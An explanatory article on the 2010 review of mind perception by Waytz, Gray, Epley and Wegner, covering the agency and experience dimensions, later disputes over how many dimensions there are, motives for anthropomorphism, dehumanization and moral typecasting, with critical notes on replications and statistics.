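# "Causes and Consequences of Mind Perception" (2010) by Waytz, Gray, Epley and Wegner

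## What is mind perception, and how many dimensions does it have?

Mind perception is the judgement that an entity (a person, a dog, a robot, a god) has mental capacities such as thinking, wanting or feeling pain. Psychologists who study it ask what people believe about an entity's mind and leave aside whether it really has one. In 2010 the psychologists Adam Waytz, Kurt Gray, Nicholas Epley and Daniel Wegner published *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, a review of this research, in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*.

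"Causes and Consequences of Mind Perception" opens with legal and political disputes over who has a mind. In 2010 the US Supreme Court ruled on corporations' free speech. As Waytz and colleagues read the decision, five justices credited corporations with minds that they could express, while the other four objected that "corporations have no consciences, no beliefs, no feelings, no thoughts, no desires". This is a loose reading, since the majority argued about who may pay for political speech and said little about psychology. In Spain, a parliamentary majority judged the evidence of mind in captive chimpanzees strong enough to grant them limited human rights. In 1879 Standing Bear, a Native American, sued the US government for recognition as a person and had to argue in court that he had a mind. He said of his hand, "If I pierce it, I shall feel pain".

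People can ask whether another entity has a mind, what state that mind is in, and how to behave towards it. Most research before 2010, under the names "theory of mind" and "mentalizing", dealt with mental states, such as what someone believes or wants. But someone who asks about these states has already assumed that the entity has a mind. Waytz and colleagues wanted to know when people make that assumption and what difference it makes. They point out that nearly all adults can reason about minds but don't always do so. A driver may see a will in a car that keeps stalling, yet very little mind in a member of a group he dislikes.

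Every such judgement has two parties, the perceiver and the perceived entity, and each can contribute causes and feel consequences. That gives the review its four cells:

| | Perceiver | Perceived entity |
|---|---|---|
| **Causes** | A need to understand and control events (effectance motivation) or to have company (sociality motivation) | Unpredictable behaviour, harmful effects, likeness to humans or to the perceiver |
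| **Consequences** | Intended events feel more intense; a watching mind improves behaviour; one mind in a moral event suggests another | Moral rights and responsibilities, or a loss of standing where people see too little mind |

### Agency and experience

The four cells are based on a model in which people perceive minds along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience is the perceived capacity to sense and feel (for example, pain, hunger or joy). Agency is the perceived capacity to plan and act (for example, self-control or thought). Waytz and colleagues support the model by pointing to similar pairs in other research. Work on personhood separates "human nature" (emotional responsiveness) from "human uniqueness" (civility, rationality, morality), and work on how people judge each other separates warmth from competence. The parallel is rough in places, because warmth mostly concerns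 whether someone means well, and a person with bad intentions can still feel pain.

The main evidence is *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), a one-page report in *Science* by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. Until then, researchers had generally assumed that mind varies along a single dimension, from less to more. The three psychologists set up a website, the Mind Survey, where visitors read short descriptions of 13 characters: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old infant, a girl of five, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, the visitor, a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a "sociable" robot that responds to people with its gaze, face and babbling voice. Each visitor then picked one of 24 topics, of which 18 were mental capacities and six were personal judgements, such as which character the visitor liked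 more. Someone who picked pain compared all 78 possible pairs of characters, rating on a five-point scale which of the two was more capable of feeling it. The site collected 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people, or about 100 surveys per topic.

For each capacity, Gray and colleagues averaged the answers into one score per character. They then calculated how strongly the capacities correlated across the 13 characters. Hunger and fear, for example, correlate if the characters that score high on hunger also score high on fear. Finally, they used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying components that could produce the pattern of correlations. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, which applies a similar method to ideas about young children, compares each capacity to a paint colour, with the components mixed in different amounts like cyan, magenta and yellow.

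Two components had eigenvalues above 1, the usual threshold, meaning that each accounted for more of the variance than a single capacity would. The first, which Gray and colleagues named Experience, had an eigenvalue of 15.85 out of a possible 18, or 88% of the variance. It included eleven capacities: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The second, Agency, had an eigenvalue of 1.46, or 8% of the variance, and included the other seven: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

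The 88% is the share of variance explained by the leading component before rotation, the step in which the analyst turns the axes until each lines up with a recognisable cluster of capacities. Rotation redistributes the variance among the components. The *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) lists the loadings after rotation, which measure how strongly each capacity goes with each component. Squaring them and adding them up gives about 48% for experience and 48% for agency, so the survey does not show that experience counts eleven times as much as agency. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) repeats the common summary that experience accounts for most of the variation, but the rotated loadings of 2007 give it little support. The 88% does show that characters with a high score on one capacity mostly had high scores on all of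 them. Consciousness, for instance, loaded almost equally on experience (0.71) and agency (0.69).

Adults, including the respondents themselves, scored highest on both agency and experience, and the dead woman had neither, according to Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007). Some other characters scored much higher on one dimension than the other. Respondents, most of whom were at least moderately religious, gave God much agency and little experience. The infant had the opposite profile, and *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) likewise describes the dog as high in experience and low in agency. Kismet had moderate agency and almost no experience. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, put it between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old on agency and roughly level with the dead woman on experience.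 Ratings did not depend much on who was answering. Gray and colleagues compared respondents by sex, age, religion, politics and other characteristics, and 23 of the 234 comparisons were statistically significant, where chance alone would yield about 12. Most of the differences they describe involved religious or afterlife belief, which was associated with seeing more agency in God and less in earthly characters.

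The six personal judgements tie the two axes to morality. A moral agent is an entity that can do right or wrong and bear responsibility for it. A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong or help, and that can therefore have moral rights. On the punishment survey, visitors imagined that both characters had caused a person's death and chose the one that deserved punishment more. Those scores correlated 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. On the harm survey, visitors chose the character that it would pain them more to harm, and the pattern reversed: 0.85 with experience, 0.26 with agency. Gray and colleagues concluded that perceived agency brings responsibility and perceived experience brings rights. Kurt Gray's own illustrations, in Harvard University's account, were the insanity defence and the decision to end life support for a patient in a vegetative state. (People also tend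 to cast an entity as agent or patient and overlook its other side, a habit psychologists call moral typecasting.)

These correlations are large, but each is calculated from 13 data points, one per character. A conventional 95% confidence interval for the 0.82 correlation runs from about 0.49 to 0.94. The remaining judgements (liking a character, saving it from destruction, making it happy, thinking it has a soul) correlated with both axes, at 0.38 to 0.72.

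Ladak and colleagues have since run a larger test, in which 975 US residents rated entities from a pool of 26 on agency, experience, moral agency and moral patiency. For the 14 AI systems in the pool, perceived experience predicted moral patiency more than twice as strongly as perceived agency did, which fits the 2007 result. The moral agency ratings fit it less well, because perceived experience predicted them about as strongly as perceived agency did. At least for machines, the link between experience and rights looks stronger than the link between agency alone and responsibility.

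### One, two, three or five

Each survey in the Mind Survey covered only one capacity, so one visitor ranked the characters for joy and another ranked them for pain. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) objected in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* that if the two rankings agree on average, it doesn't follow that anyone regards joy and pain as the same sort of thing. They instead had each person rate a single entity on 40 capacities. In one study, 405 Americans judged either a beetle or a robot, chosen because people disagree about what beetles and robots can do. In another, 431 people each judged one of 21 entities, ranging from a stapler to a human adult.

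Three factors emerged every time, and both experience and agency were split across them. "Body" covered hunger, pain and tiredness, and accounted for 36 to 40% of the variance. "Heart" (26 to 31%) covered embarrassment, pride and guilt, but also self-restraint and telling right from wrong, which belong to agency in the 2007 model. "Mind" (16 to 20%) combined seeing and hearing with memory and working toward a goal. Free will fell under "Body", which surprised the authors. They suspect that ordinary people take "free will" to mean the ability to start moving without a push from outside.

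Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, began by noting that several capacities in the 2007 study loaded almost equally on both dimensions, and that the agency list put planning next to emotion recognition and memory, which do not look especially agentic. With longer lists of capacities, Malle also found three dimensions: affect; moral and mental regulation; and "reality interaction", which runs from perceiving and remembering to communicating. Malle matched these to Weisman's body, heart and mind, in that order, but disputed the names, because nearly half of the items that loaded strongly on "body" are basic emotions such as fear and calm. The two models are therefore more alike than their labels. But when 159 people were asked which capacities they would *want* a robot to have, their answers formed five components rather than three, with affect splitting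 into negative and positive feelings and morality separating from social understanding.

Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) then returned to a one-dimensional account in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*. Their participants rated every entity on every capacity, and a single component explained 80 to 85% of the variance in each of four studies.

| Study | Task for each person | Capacities | Entities | Averaging over people before analysis | Dimensions |
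|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | Compare all entities on one capacity | 18 | 13 | Yes | 2 |
| Weisman and colleagues, main studies | Rate one or two entities on all capacities | 40 | 2 or 21 | No | 3 |
| Weisman and colleagues, 2007 method | Compare all entities on one capacity | 18 or 40 | 13 | Yes | 2 |
| Malle | Rate one entity on all capacities | 28 to 60 | 1 to 16 | No | 3, or 5 for desired capacities |
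| Tzelios and colleagues | Rate all entities on all capacities | 6 to 9 | 40 or 43 | Yes | 1 |

Weisman and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. They reran the 2007 survey with 248 people and found two dimensions close to agency and experience, which explained 42% and 39% of the variance. They note the contrast with the original 88% and 8%, but their figures are for rotated components and the original ones are for unrotated components. They ran the survey again with 549 people and their own list of 40 capacities, and again found two dimensions, so a longer list is not enough to produce body, heart and mind. This does not quite show that the task explains the difference, because the analysis also changed. The 2007 method averages answers across people before analysing them, while Weisman and colleagues analysed individual answers in their main studies.

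There is some evidence for separating the two. Tzelios and colleagues varied the order of the task, so that some students rated one entity on every capacity before moving to the next, and others rated every entity on one capacity at a time. Averaging over people gave one dimension in both cases, which suggests that the single dimension comes largely from the averaging. Averaging removes the disagreements between people and leaves only the differences between entities. Individual ratings of a beetle keep those disagreements, so if people who think beetles feel pain also tend to think they feel hunger and tiredness, a "body" factor appears.

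Bögemann, Harris and Nestler (2025), in *A question of perspective*, tested this account directly by separating differences between entities from differences between perceivers within the same data. In two online samples, of 157 and 150 people, the differences between entities gave two dimensions in line with agency and experience. The differences between perceivers gave three, in line with body, heart and mind, and these were related to the perceivers' personality and spiritual beliefs. This is the best answer so far to whether mind perception has two dimensions or three, but the samples are small and both come from the same team.

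It doesn't explain why Tzelios and colleagues found a single dimension, since they analysed averaged ratings and should have found two. The ratings themselves may not be so different from those of 2007. The leading component accounted for 80 to 85% of the variance, which is, if anything, slightly less than the 88% in 2007. Part of the explanation is probably the cut-off for keeping components, for which Tzelios and colleagues applied nine rules. One of them, the "broken stick", imagines a stick broken at random into as many pieces as there are capacities, and keeps a component only if its share of the variance is larger than the average share of the matching piece. With 18 capacities, the second-longest piece averages about 14% of the stick. The second component in 2007 accounted for 8% of the variance, so under this rule Gray and colleagues would have reported one dimension too.

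The choice of entities probably matters as well. The 2022 list included a rock, a chair, a tree and a virus, which have almost none of any capacity, and many humans who have a lot of most of them. Such a wide range increases the variation along the main dimension. Tzelios and colleagues concede that six to nine capacities may miss much of mental life, and that their participants, between 37 and 156 psychology students per study, were a narrow group.

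A small component can still be worth keeping. In *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, agency and experience had a high correlation of 0.63 across a range of people and animals, but more than half of the variance in each was unshared. The researchers kept the two separate to test whether agency predicts judgements about killing and experience predicts judgements about torture. The 2007 results on punishment and harm also support keeping both dimensions, because a single scale of "more or less mind" cannot explain why respondents would punish one set of characters and avoid harming another.

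As Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, all of these studies collect judgements about many capacities, then reduce them to a few dimensions. The choice of capacities therefore limits which dimensions can appear. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 Americans rate ChatGPT on 20 mental states, ten chosen to represent intelligence and ten to represent experience. They found two components, which explained 45% and 19% of the variance. The list didn't include hunger, pain or tiredness, so a "body" factor had little chance to appear. Using the 2007 capacities, *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* reports three components in its first experiment, and two once the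 researchers had limited the analysis to two. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* reports two components from the same 18 capacities, but with desire, pride, consciousness and personality moved from experience to agency. *Perceived AGI* (2026) calls the number of dimensions "genuinely unsettled", which seems fair.

The number of dimensions may also depend on where the participants live. Tzelios and colleagues describe a later study, with 23 capacities and samples from several cultures, that found good support for the dimensions of body, heart and mind in the United States and weaker support elsewhere. The 2007 respondents were self-selected visitors to a psychology website, and 78% were white and 70% Christian.

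The number of dimensions matters less to the review than it might seem, because Waytz and colleagues mostly use agency and experience to compare beings, for example in who gets rights and who gets blame. The two dimensions have the best support for this use. The more general claim that people think about minds in terms of these two capacities has weaker support, which affects the review's account of dehumanization, the denial of human mental capacities to people. With two dimensions, perceivers can dehumanize someone in two ways, by denying their agency or denying their experience. Weisman and colleagues fit the known forms into their own scheme of body, heart and mind, where a person seen as a machine has a mind but no body or heart, and a person seen as an animal is mostly body. They also point to a form that the two-dimensional model has no place for, in which perceivers exaggerate someone's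 heart at the expense of body or mind.

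## What leads people to see a mind in something?

The review's two categories of causes grew out of an earlier theory of anthropomorphism, the attribution of humanlike traits or mental states to something nonhuman. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed three factors that determine when people anthropomorphize. Two are motives. Effectance motivation is the desire to understand, predict and control events, and sociality motivation is the desire to form and keep social connections. The third factor, "elicited agent knowledge", is what the perceiver knows about humans and how readily the entity brings that knowledge to mind.

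The theory departs from David Hume, who wrote in 1757 of a universal human tendency to conceive of all beings as like ourselves. In *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, Waytz (2013) credits Hume with spotting the triggers (ignorance of causes and anxiety about the future) but objects to the word "universal". The tendency can vary even within one person. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Nicholas Epley gives the example of someone who starts a car without a thought one morning and pleads with it the next. The 2010 review places the two motives among the causes that lie in the perceiver, and applies them to the perception of people as well as things. The third factor appears mainly among the causes that lie in whatever is perceived, as its likeness to humans.

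### The need to understand and predict

Waytz and colleagues illustrate effectance motivation with a car that seems mindless until it stalls and stops responding as the driver expects. They argue that intentions, desires and feelings are the best explanations people have for the behaviour of anything that acts independently, so people turn to them when other explanations fail. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of geometric shapes moving around a screen, and all but one viewer described it as a human drama. Heider later wrote that without motives and feelings the film is "a chaos of juxtaposed items".

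Barrett and Johnson (2003) tested the effect of control with marbles and an electromagnet. Participants who operated the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while those who had no control over it did so significantly more often. This fits the theory that a frustrated wish for control leads people to see minds. But the participants who operated the magnet could also explain every movement, so the difference may instead come from what the two groups knew.

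The main experiments, which Waytz summarises, are by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010). In the first, the more often people's computers malfunctioned, the more of a mind they saw in them. In three others, participants attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that worked unpredictably than to ones that worked predictably. Brain scans also showed more activity for unpredictable gadgets in regions that people use to think about other minds. Epley told Chicago Booth that seeing a mind in a gadget "may not be mere metaphor". The scans alone can't establish that, because these regions are also active during other kinds of thought. The review cites a study in which part of the medial prefrontal cortex, one such region, was active when people considered their own preferences.

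In the remaining experiment, participants watched videos of a robot, and the researchers offered a randomly chosen half of them money for predicting what it would do. Those offered money anthropomorphized the robot more. This is the most useful result of the set because the experiment changed the perceivers' motive but kept the robot the same.

The review needs such a result because it treats unpredictability as both the perceiver's uncertainty and a property of the perceived entity. Most of the experiments vary only the entity, so they could have produced the same results even if people had no motive to predict. As *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* explains, the three-factor theory also implies that an unpredictable agent looks more autonomous. Autonomy is a human characteristic, so unpredictability might make a robot look more human, much as a face does.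 Two other studies give the motive some further support. In one, people who expected to interact with an unpredictable robot anthropomorphized it more than people who expected a predictable robot or no interaction. In the other, viewers saw more humanlike qualities in a dog that moved unpredictably than in one that moved predictably, and viewers with a strong general desire for control saw more of these qualities in both dogs.

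Waytz and colleagues also cite research on religion and on seeing purpose in nature. People believe more in a controlling God after thinking about times when they lacked control or being prompted to think about randomness. Reminders of death also increase belief in God and other supernatural agents. Adults distracted by another task are more likely to accept that the sun radiates in order to nurture life, and young children and Alzheimer's patients make similar judgements. These findings about purpose are only loosely related to the claim, because someone can see a purpose in sunshine without thinking that the sun has a mind, and distraction makes it harder to work out a cause but doesn't obviously increase anyone's desire to find one.

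The review left open whether seeing a mind satisfies the need to understand, and Waytz describes one study that bears on this. Participants watched short films of a set of moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. They wrote about two of the four as if they were human and about the other two objectively, and felt that they understood the humanized ones better and could better predict what they would do. That doesn't mean their predictions were actually better, and Waytz asks whether a chess player who humanizes the computer is any more likely to beat it. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* also concludes that uncertainty may lead people to see minds, and that seeing minds may in turn make the world feel more predictable.

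### The need for company

Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008) proposed in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* that people who lack human company may make up for it with nonhuman company. In their first study, people who scored higher on a loneliness questionnaire attributed more human traits to gadgets such as Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away if the sleeper ignores it. In two further studies, the researchers used film clips and other cues to make some participants feel lonely. These participants saw more sympathy and considerateness in animals, and reported more belief in ghosts, angels and God. Other negative moods did not explain the effect. The researchers said the effect was not large enough to make atheists devoutly religious.

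Later tests of this claim have had conflicting results. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (Bartz et al., 2016) again found the link between loneliness and anthropomorphism, in a larger sample of 178 people. It also found that people anthropomorphize less after a reminder of a close, supportive relationship, which suggests that the need for belonging is a cause of anthropomorphism and not just a correlate. Attachment anxiety, which combines an intense desire for closeness with a fear of abandonment, predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. This makes sense if people anthropomorphize because they are actively seeking company, since a lonely person may have stopped seeking it.

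*Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024) then surveyed 885 Americans about gadgets, pets and supernatural beings, and found weak to no support for the link. The study was a registered report, a format in which reviewers accept the plan before the researchers collect any data, so a disappointing result can't prevent publication. Chambers (2024), the study's editor, called it a non-replication in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*.

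The survey tested only whether chronic loneliness correlated with anthropomorphism. It did not try to make anyone feel lonely, so it did not retest the two 2008 experiments. *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*, the survey team's answer to a peer reviewer, lists other limitations: many responses were at the bottom of the scale, the measures of anthropomorphism barely correlated with each other, and the gadgets were those of the original study, by then some 15 years old. It adds that critics can fault a replication whether it keeps the old materials or updates them. If hardly anyone sees a mind in a gadget, answers vary little, and a link with loneliness is harder to detect.

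In the same survey, though, people who thought a gadget less controllable anthropomorphized it more, as effectance motivation predicts. The gadget ratings could therefore reflect one of the theory's two motives, even though they showed little sign of the other. With 885 people, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.07 either way, compared with about 0.15 for 178 people. A real correlation of around 0.1 could look convincing in one sample and negligible in another, so the two studies may not contradict each other, but any link is probably weak.

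The evidence on induced loneliness is also mixed, as Chambers notes. The sharpest conflict comes from three studies in China by Jianning Dang and Li Liu, which Hedrih (2023) describes in *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots*. In the first, 299 adults recalled times when they felt connected to others, recalled times when they felt disconnected, or did neither. They then watched a man knock over a robot and rated how much it could think, feel pain or have free will. The connected group saw the most humanity in the robot, while the disconnected group gave about the same ratings as the controls. Dang and Liu suggest that people who feel connected take a more genuine interest in social contact and extend that interest to robots. Their second study, with 200 people, fitted this account. In the third, they used false feedback to raise or lower people's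 interest in robots, and anthropomorphism rose or fell with it.

Dang and Liu thus used reminders similar to those of Bartz and colleagues but got the opposite result. Differences between the entities may explain this. Few people would think of an alarm clock as a potential friend, whereas one of the Chinese studies featured a companion robot designed to evoke love, which someone at ease with others might welcome. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the disconnected group saw no more in the robot than the controls did. Epley told Chicago Booth that people anthropomorphize first and above all for social reasons, but the later evidence better supports the wish to understand and control as the main reason.

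### What the entity contributes

The third factor is people's knowledge of humans, especially themselves. They know more about humans than about most other things, so they use that knowledge to reason about things they understand less well. Waytz and colleagues give the example of young children in industrialized cities, who attribute human capacities to animals before they have learned much biology. People draw on this knowledge more readily when something resembles a human. Waytz and colleagues cite resemblance in looks and in speed, since people see more mind in things that move at a humanlike pace. For robots, *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* adds voice, gestures and seeming to belong to the perceiver's own group.

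Harmful outcomes also make an entity seem more intentional. Morewedge (2009) had people play games for money against an unknown opponent. After losses or unfair splits, they were more likely to conclude that the opponent was an intentional agent and not a mindless computer. The review lists similar results for people and God. People's evil deeds seem more intentional than their good ones, and belief in God's plans is stronger when people try to explain suffering than when they try to explain salvation. Waytz and colleagues suggest that bad events make people search harder for a cause, which is a form of effectance motivation. The findings involve different judgments, though, since players in the money games judged whether an opponent had a mind at all, while people judging an evil deed already assume that the person has a mind and decide only whether the act was deliberate.

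People see more mind in others who are similar to them, and more in those they like than in those they dislike. In one study the review cites, participants judged people who shared their political beliefs to be rational, and thought those who disagreed were less capable of "logical analysis" and an "objective perspective".

### Seeing less mind in other people

People can also see less mind in others, and the review uses this to explain dehumanization. They attribute fewer secondary emotions, such as humiliation and nostalgia, to members of an out-group (a group they don't belong to) than to members of their own group. They are less likely to call out-group members imaginative or analytical, and they sometimes liken them to animals. People dehumanize those who have rejected them, and when they focus on someone's body, they see that person as less mentally capable.

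Power may make people less likely to see minds in others. Waytz and colleagues reason that if people see minds to gain control, those who already have control should see fewer of them. They cite experiments in which people in powerful roles were more inclined to treat others as means to an end and less inclined to describe out-group members with distinctively human traits.

The review adds that out-group members evoke less activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. The study usually cited for this, Harris and Fiske (2006), concerned what its title calls "extreme out-groups", such as homeless people and drug addicts, so it is a narrow basis for a claim about out-groups in general.

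Enock and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic objection in *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*. Earlier studies had mostly asked about human traits that people admire, such as civility and rationality, so a low rating for an out-group might reflect only dislike. Enock and colleagues added unpleasant human traits, such as jealousy and corruption. Participants attributed the admirable traits more to their own group and the unpleasant ones more to political opponents, immigrants and criminals. Corruption requires a mind at least as much as honesty does, so this looks like hostility without any denial of mind. The study of political beliefs has the same weakness, because "logical analysis" is also something people admire.

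Harriet Over made a broader case against the dehumanization research in the same year. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam replied in *Seven clarifications on the psychology of dehumanization* that the criticism assumed too narrow a version of the idea. They argued that dehumanization comes in degrees and takes several forms, and that people can regard others as less human without thinking of them as literally nonhuman. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it doesn't address the problem with studies that measured only admirable traits, which can't distinguish seeing less mind in a person from simply thinking less of them.

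According to the review, harmful entities seem more intentional and disliked people seem more mindless. These claims are in tension because an enemy is usually both harmful and disliked. To resolve this, Waytz and Young (2014), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, suggest that people who want to predict an enemy attend to its agency (its plans and intentions), while people who want to make friends with it attend to its experience (its feelings). In their first three experiments, Americans imagined working for a government organization that wanted either to predict a hostile country's next moves or to form an alliance with it. They then judged how much the country's agency and experience mattered for that goal.

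| Experiment | People | Country | Measure | Goal: predict | Goal: affiliate | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | Unnamed enemy | Average rank of agency items among six capacities (1 = most important) | 2.40 | 3.01 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 224 | Unnamed enemy | Share of a $100 million budget for studying agency | 65.6% | 59.5% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 306 | China | Focus, from 1 (agency) to 7 (experience) | 3.06 | 3.89 | 0.47 |

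Attention shifted as predicted in each experiment, but the motive to affiliate never led people to prioritize experience over agency. Both groups prioritized agency in the first two experiments, and in the third the affiliation group gave the two nearly equal weight. Waytz and Young connect this with earlier work in which people readily said that a group plans or intends something but were reluctant to say that it feels anything.

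All three measures also forced a trade-off between agency and experience. For example, participants who put more money into studying agency left less for studying experience, so the results cannot show which of the two the motives affected. In the fourth experiment, participants suggested ways for the United States either to outsmart Iran or to find common ground with it, and then rated Iran's capacities for agency and experience separately on seven-point scales. After exclusions, 218 people remained. Those who had looked for common ground gave Iran somewhat more experience (4.63 against 4.22, just short of the usual threshold for significance), while the agency ratings hardly differed (5.31 against 5.38). The wish to affiliate may therefore make people more willing to see feelings in an opponent, but there is little sign that the wish to predict makes them see more agency. None of the four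 experiments included a group without either goal. All of them asked about countries, so they do not show whether the same motives change how people see an individual Chinese or Iranian person.

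## What follows when people see a mind, or fail to?

Waytz and colleagues argue that an event feels more intense when people see a mind behind it. For example, a branch that falls on someone's head matters more if another person dropped it than if the wind blew it down. A person who means harm may try again, so the victim has reason to pay attention and respond. Waytz and colleagues also say that people behave better when they think a mind is watching them, and that once people see one mind in a moral event, they look for another.

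### Shocks given on purpose

The main evidence on intensity is an experiment that Gray and Wegner (2008) report in *The Sting of Intentional Pain*. Each participant met a partner, who was secretly working for the researchers, and then sat in a separate room. On some trials the partner could assign the participant one of two tasks, judging the pitch of tones or rating the discomfort of an electric shock. In the intentional condition, the partner chose the shock. In the unintentional condition, the partner chose the tones, but a computer swapped the tasks and the participant got the shock. Participants knew about the swap and knew that their partner didn't.

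The 43 people in the analysis rated intended shocks at 3.62 on a seven-point discomfort scale, and unintended shocks at 3.00. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.05 to 1.2 points, so the true effect could be large or close to zero. Over repeated shocks, discomfort fell in the unintentional condition, as it normally does, but stayed level in the intentional one. Gray and Wegner concluded that malice keeps pain from fading.

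Alternatively, the partner's kindness in the unintentional condition, in trying to spare the participant a shock, may have eased the pain. Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2015) separated the effects of kindness and selfishness in *Social redistribution of pain and money*. Pairs of strangers divided 24 shocks, and the 25 people who received them rated shocks assigned either by the other player or by chance. When the other player had accepted 18 shocks and left them six, they rated the six as 0.65 points milder on a ten-point scale than six shocks assigned by chance. When the other player had left them 18, their ratings hardly differed from those for 18 shocks assigned by chance. So kindness reduced the pain, but selfishness did not add to it. Story and colleagues suggest that pain ratings level off as the number of shocks increases, which would have left little room for selfishness to raise them.

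Karos, Meulders and colleagues, in *Hide your Pain*, did find more pain when the other person seemed hostile. They gave 32 women ten shocks from each of two actors. The harsh actor chose ten from a range of one to ten, and the lenient actor chose ten from a range of ten to 20. The women rated the pain at 6.18 out of ten with the harsh actor and 5.71 with the lenient one. When they could give shocks in return, they chose an average of 8.5 for the harsh actor and 3.8 for the lenient one, which fits the idea that people need to respond to intended harm. But the lenient actor also expressed concern for the women, so kindness could again explain the difference in pain. In the team's earlier experiment, *The influence of social threat on pain, aggression, and empathy* (2018), the milder partner had no choice about the number of shocks, and the pain felt no more intense with the hostile partner.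 Karos and colleagues put this down mainly to differences between participants and to a comparison condition that still felt threatening. Together, though, these experiments are better evidence that kindness reduces pain than that malice increases it.

### Being watched

Believers generally assume that gods and spirits can watch them at any time. Waytz and colleagues infer that a reminder of God should make people behave better. They cite Shariff and Norenzayan (2007), who had participants unscramble sentences and then split ten dollars with an anonymous stranger. Participants whose sentences contained words such as "God" and "divine" left the stranger $4.22 on average, compared with $1.84 for those who saw no religious words. Haley and Fessler (2005) found that people were also more generous in a similar game when the computer screen showed a pair of stylized eyes.

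The review is slightly imprecise about this evidence. It cites the experiment with eyes as showing less cheating, but that experiment measured generosity. It also cites a study by Bering and colleagues (2005) to support the claim that reminders of God reduce cheating, but the unseen watcher in that study was supposedly the ghost of a dead student.

The effect of religious words has not held up well in direct retests. FORRT's *God Is Watching You*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the 2007 experiment, by Gomes and McCullough (2015) and by Miyatake and Higuchi (2017) with Japanese students. The same database also records failed replications of other supposed effects of thinking about God, with two for risk-taking, under *Anticipating Divine Protection*, and one for willingness to rely on artificial intelligence, under *Thinking about God increases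 acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*.

A 2016 meta-analysis by Shariff and colleagues was more favourable. Across 93 studies, religious reminders affected religious people but had no reliable effect on others. That pattern makes sense if the reminders work by bringing a watching God to mind, since atheists don't believe in one. It also fits a simpler explanation, that religious words remind believers of their moral duties without making them feel watched. Northover and colleagues (2017) ran two meta-analyses of studies that used pictures of eyes and found no increase in generosity.

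These failures concern subtle cues in a laboratory, so we can infer little from them about people who firmly believe that God is watching, or about real audiences, which Waytz and colleagues say make people readier to punish wrongdoers. They also give paranoid schizophrenia as an example of the harm in seeing watchers everywhere, since people with the disorder may believe that others are constantly scrutinizing them.

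### Victims and culprits

Waytz and colleagues argue that people carry a template of moral events with two roles, a moral agent who acts and a moral patient who receives the act. A murder, for example, needs a murderer and a victim, and a donation needs a donor and a recipient. If only one role is filled, people tend to fill the other. Someone who suffers looks for a person to blame, or for an animal or God if there is no such person. In one medieval case, people found a pig beside a dead child, put it on trial and hanged it.

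Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) collect further evidence in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*. In one study, people read about someone burning a flag. The more immoral they thought this was, the more painful they judged a stubbed toe or a cut finger to be, but their ratings of how disgusting some foods were did not vary with their moral judgment. In another study, strong belief in God was more common in US states with poorer health. That correlation is weak support, because poorer and sicker states differ from others in many ways besides how much their residents suffer.

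The template also leads to moral typecasting, the habit of seeing someone in only one of the two roles. Gray and Wegner (2009) tested this in *Moral Typecasting* with an imaginary drug called Salinex, which causes a few minutes of pain. Participants divided three pills between the two people in every possible pair from a group of seven: the Dalai Lama, Mother Teresa, a teacher, a radiology technician, an orphan, a rape victim and the serial killer Ted Bundy. A second group of participants divided pills that caused pleasure.

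Participants gave the most pain to Bundy, followed by the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa, then the teacher and the technician, and the least to the orphan and the rape victim. The order reversed for pleasure. Gray and Wegner explain that people see heroes as agents and therefore as less sensitive to pain. One participant reasoned that the Dalai Lama, after all his good works, could "take the pain".

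The setup pushed people in this direction, since the instructions mentioned that some people are more sensitive than others, and three pills can't be divided equally. The choice of a monk and a nun as heroes also matters, because both are known for self-denial and participants may have supposed that either would volunteer for the pain and give up the pleasure. The gap between the heroes and the ordinary people was much larger for pleasure than for pain. A firefighter or a surgeon would have been a better test.

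Another of the 2009 experiments tested whether the presence of a hero or a victim changes how people see a bystander. Participants read that terrorists had boarded a train carrying David, a science teacher, and either a decorated Red Cross pilot or a frightened orphan. David seemed able to withstand less torture when he was with the pilot, and more responsible for the passengers' successful revolt when he was with the orphan. Gray and Wegner take this to mean that people cast David in whichever role is missing, but almost anyone looks fragile next to a war hero, so an ordinary contrast would have the same effect.

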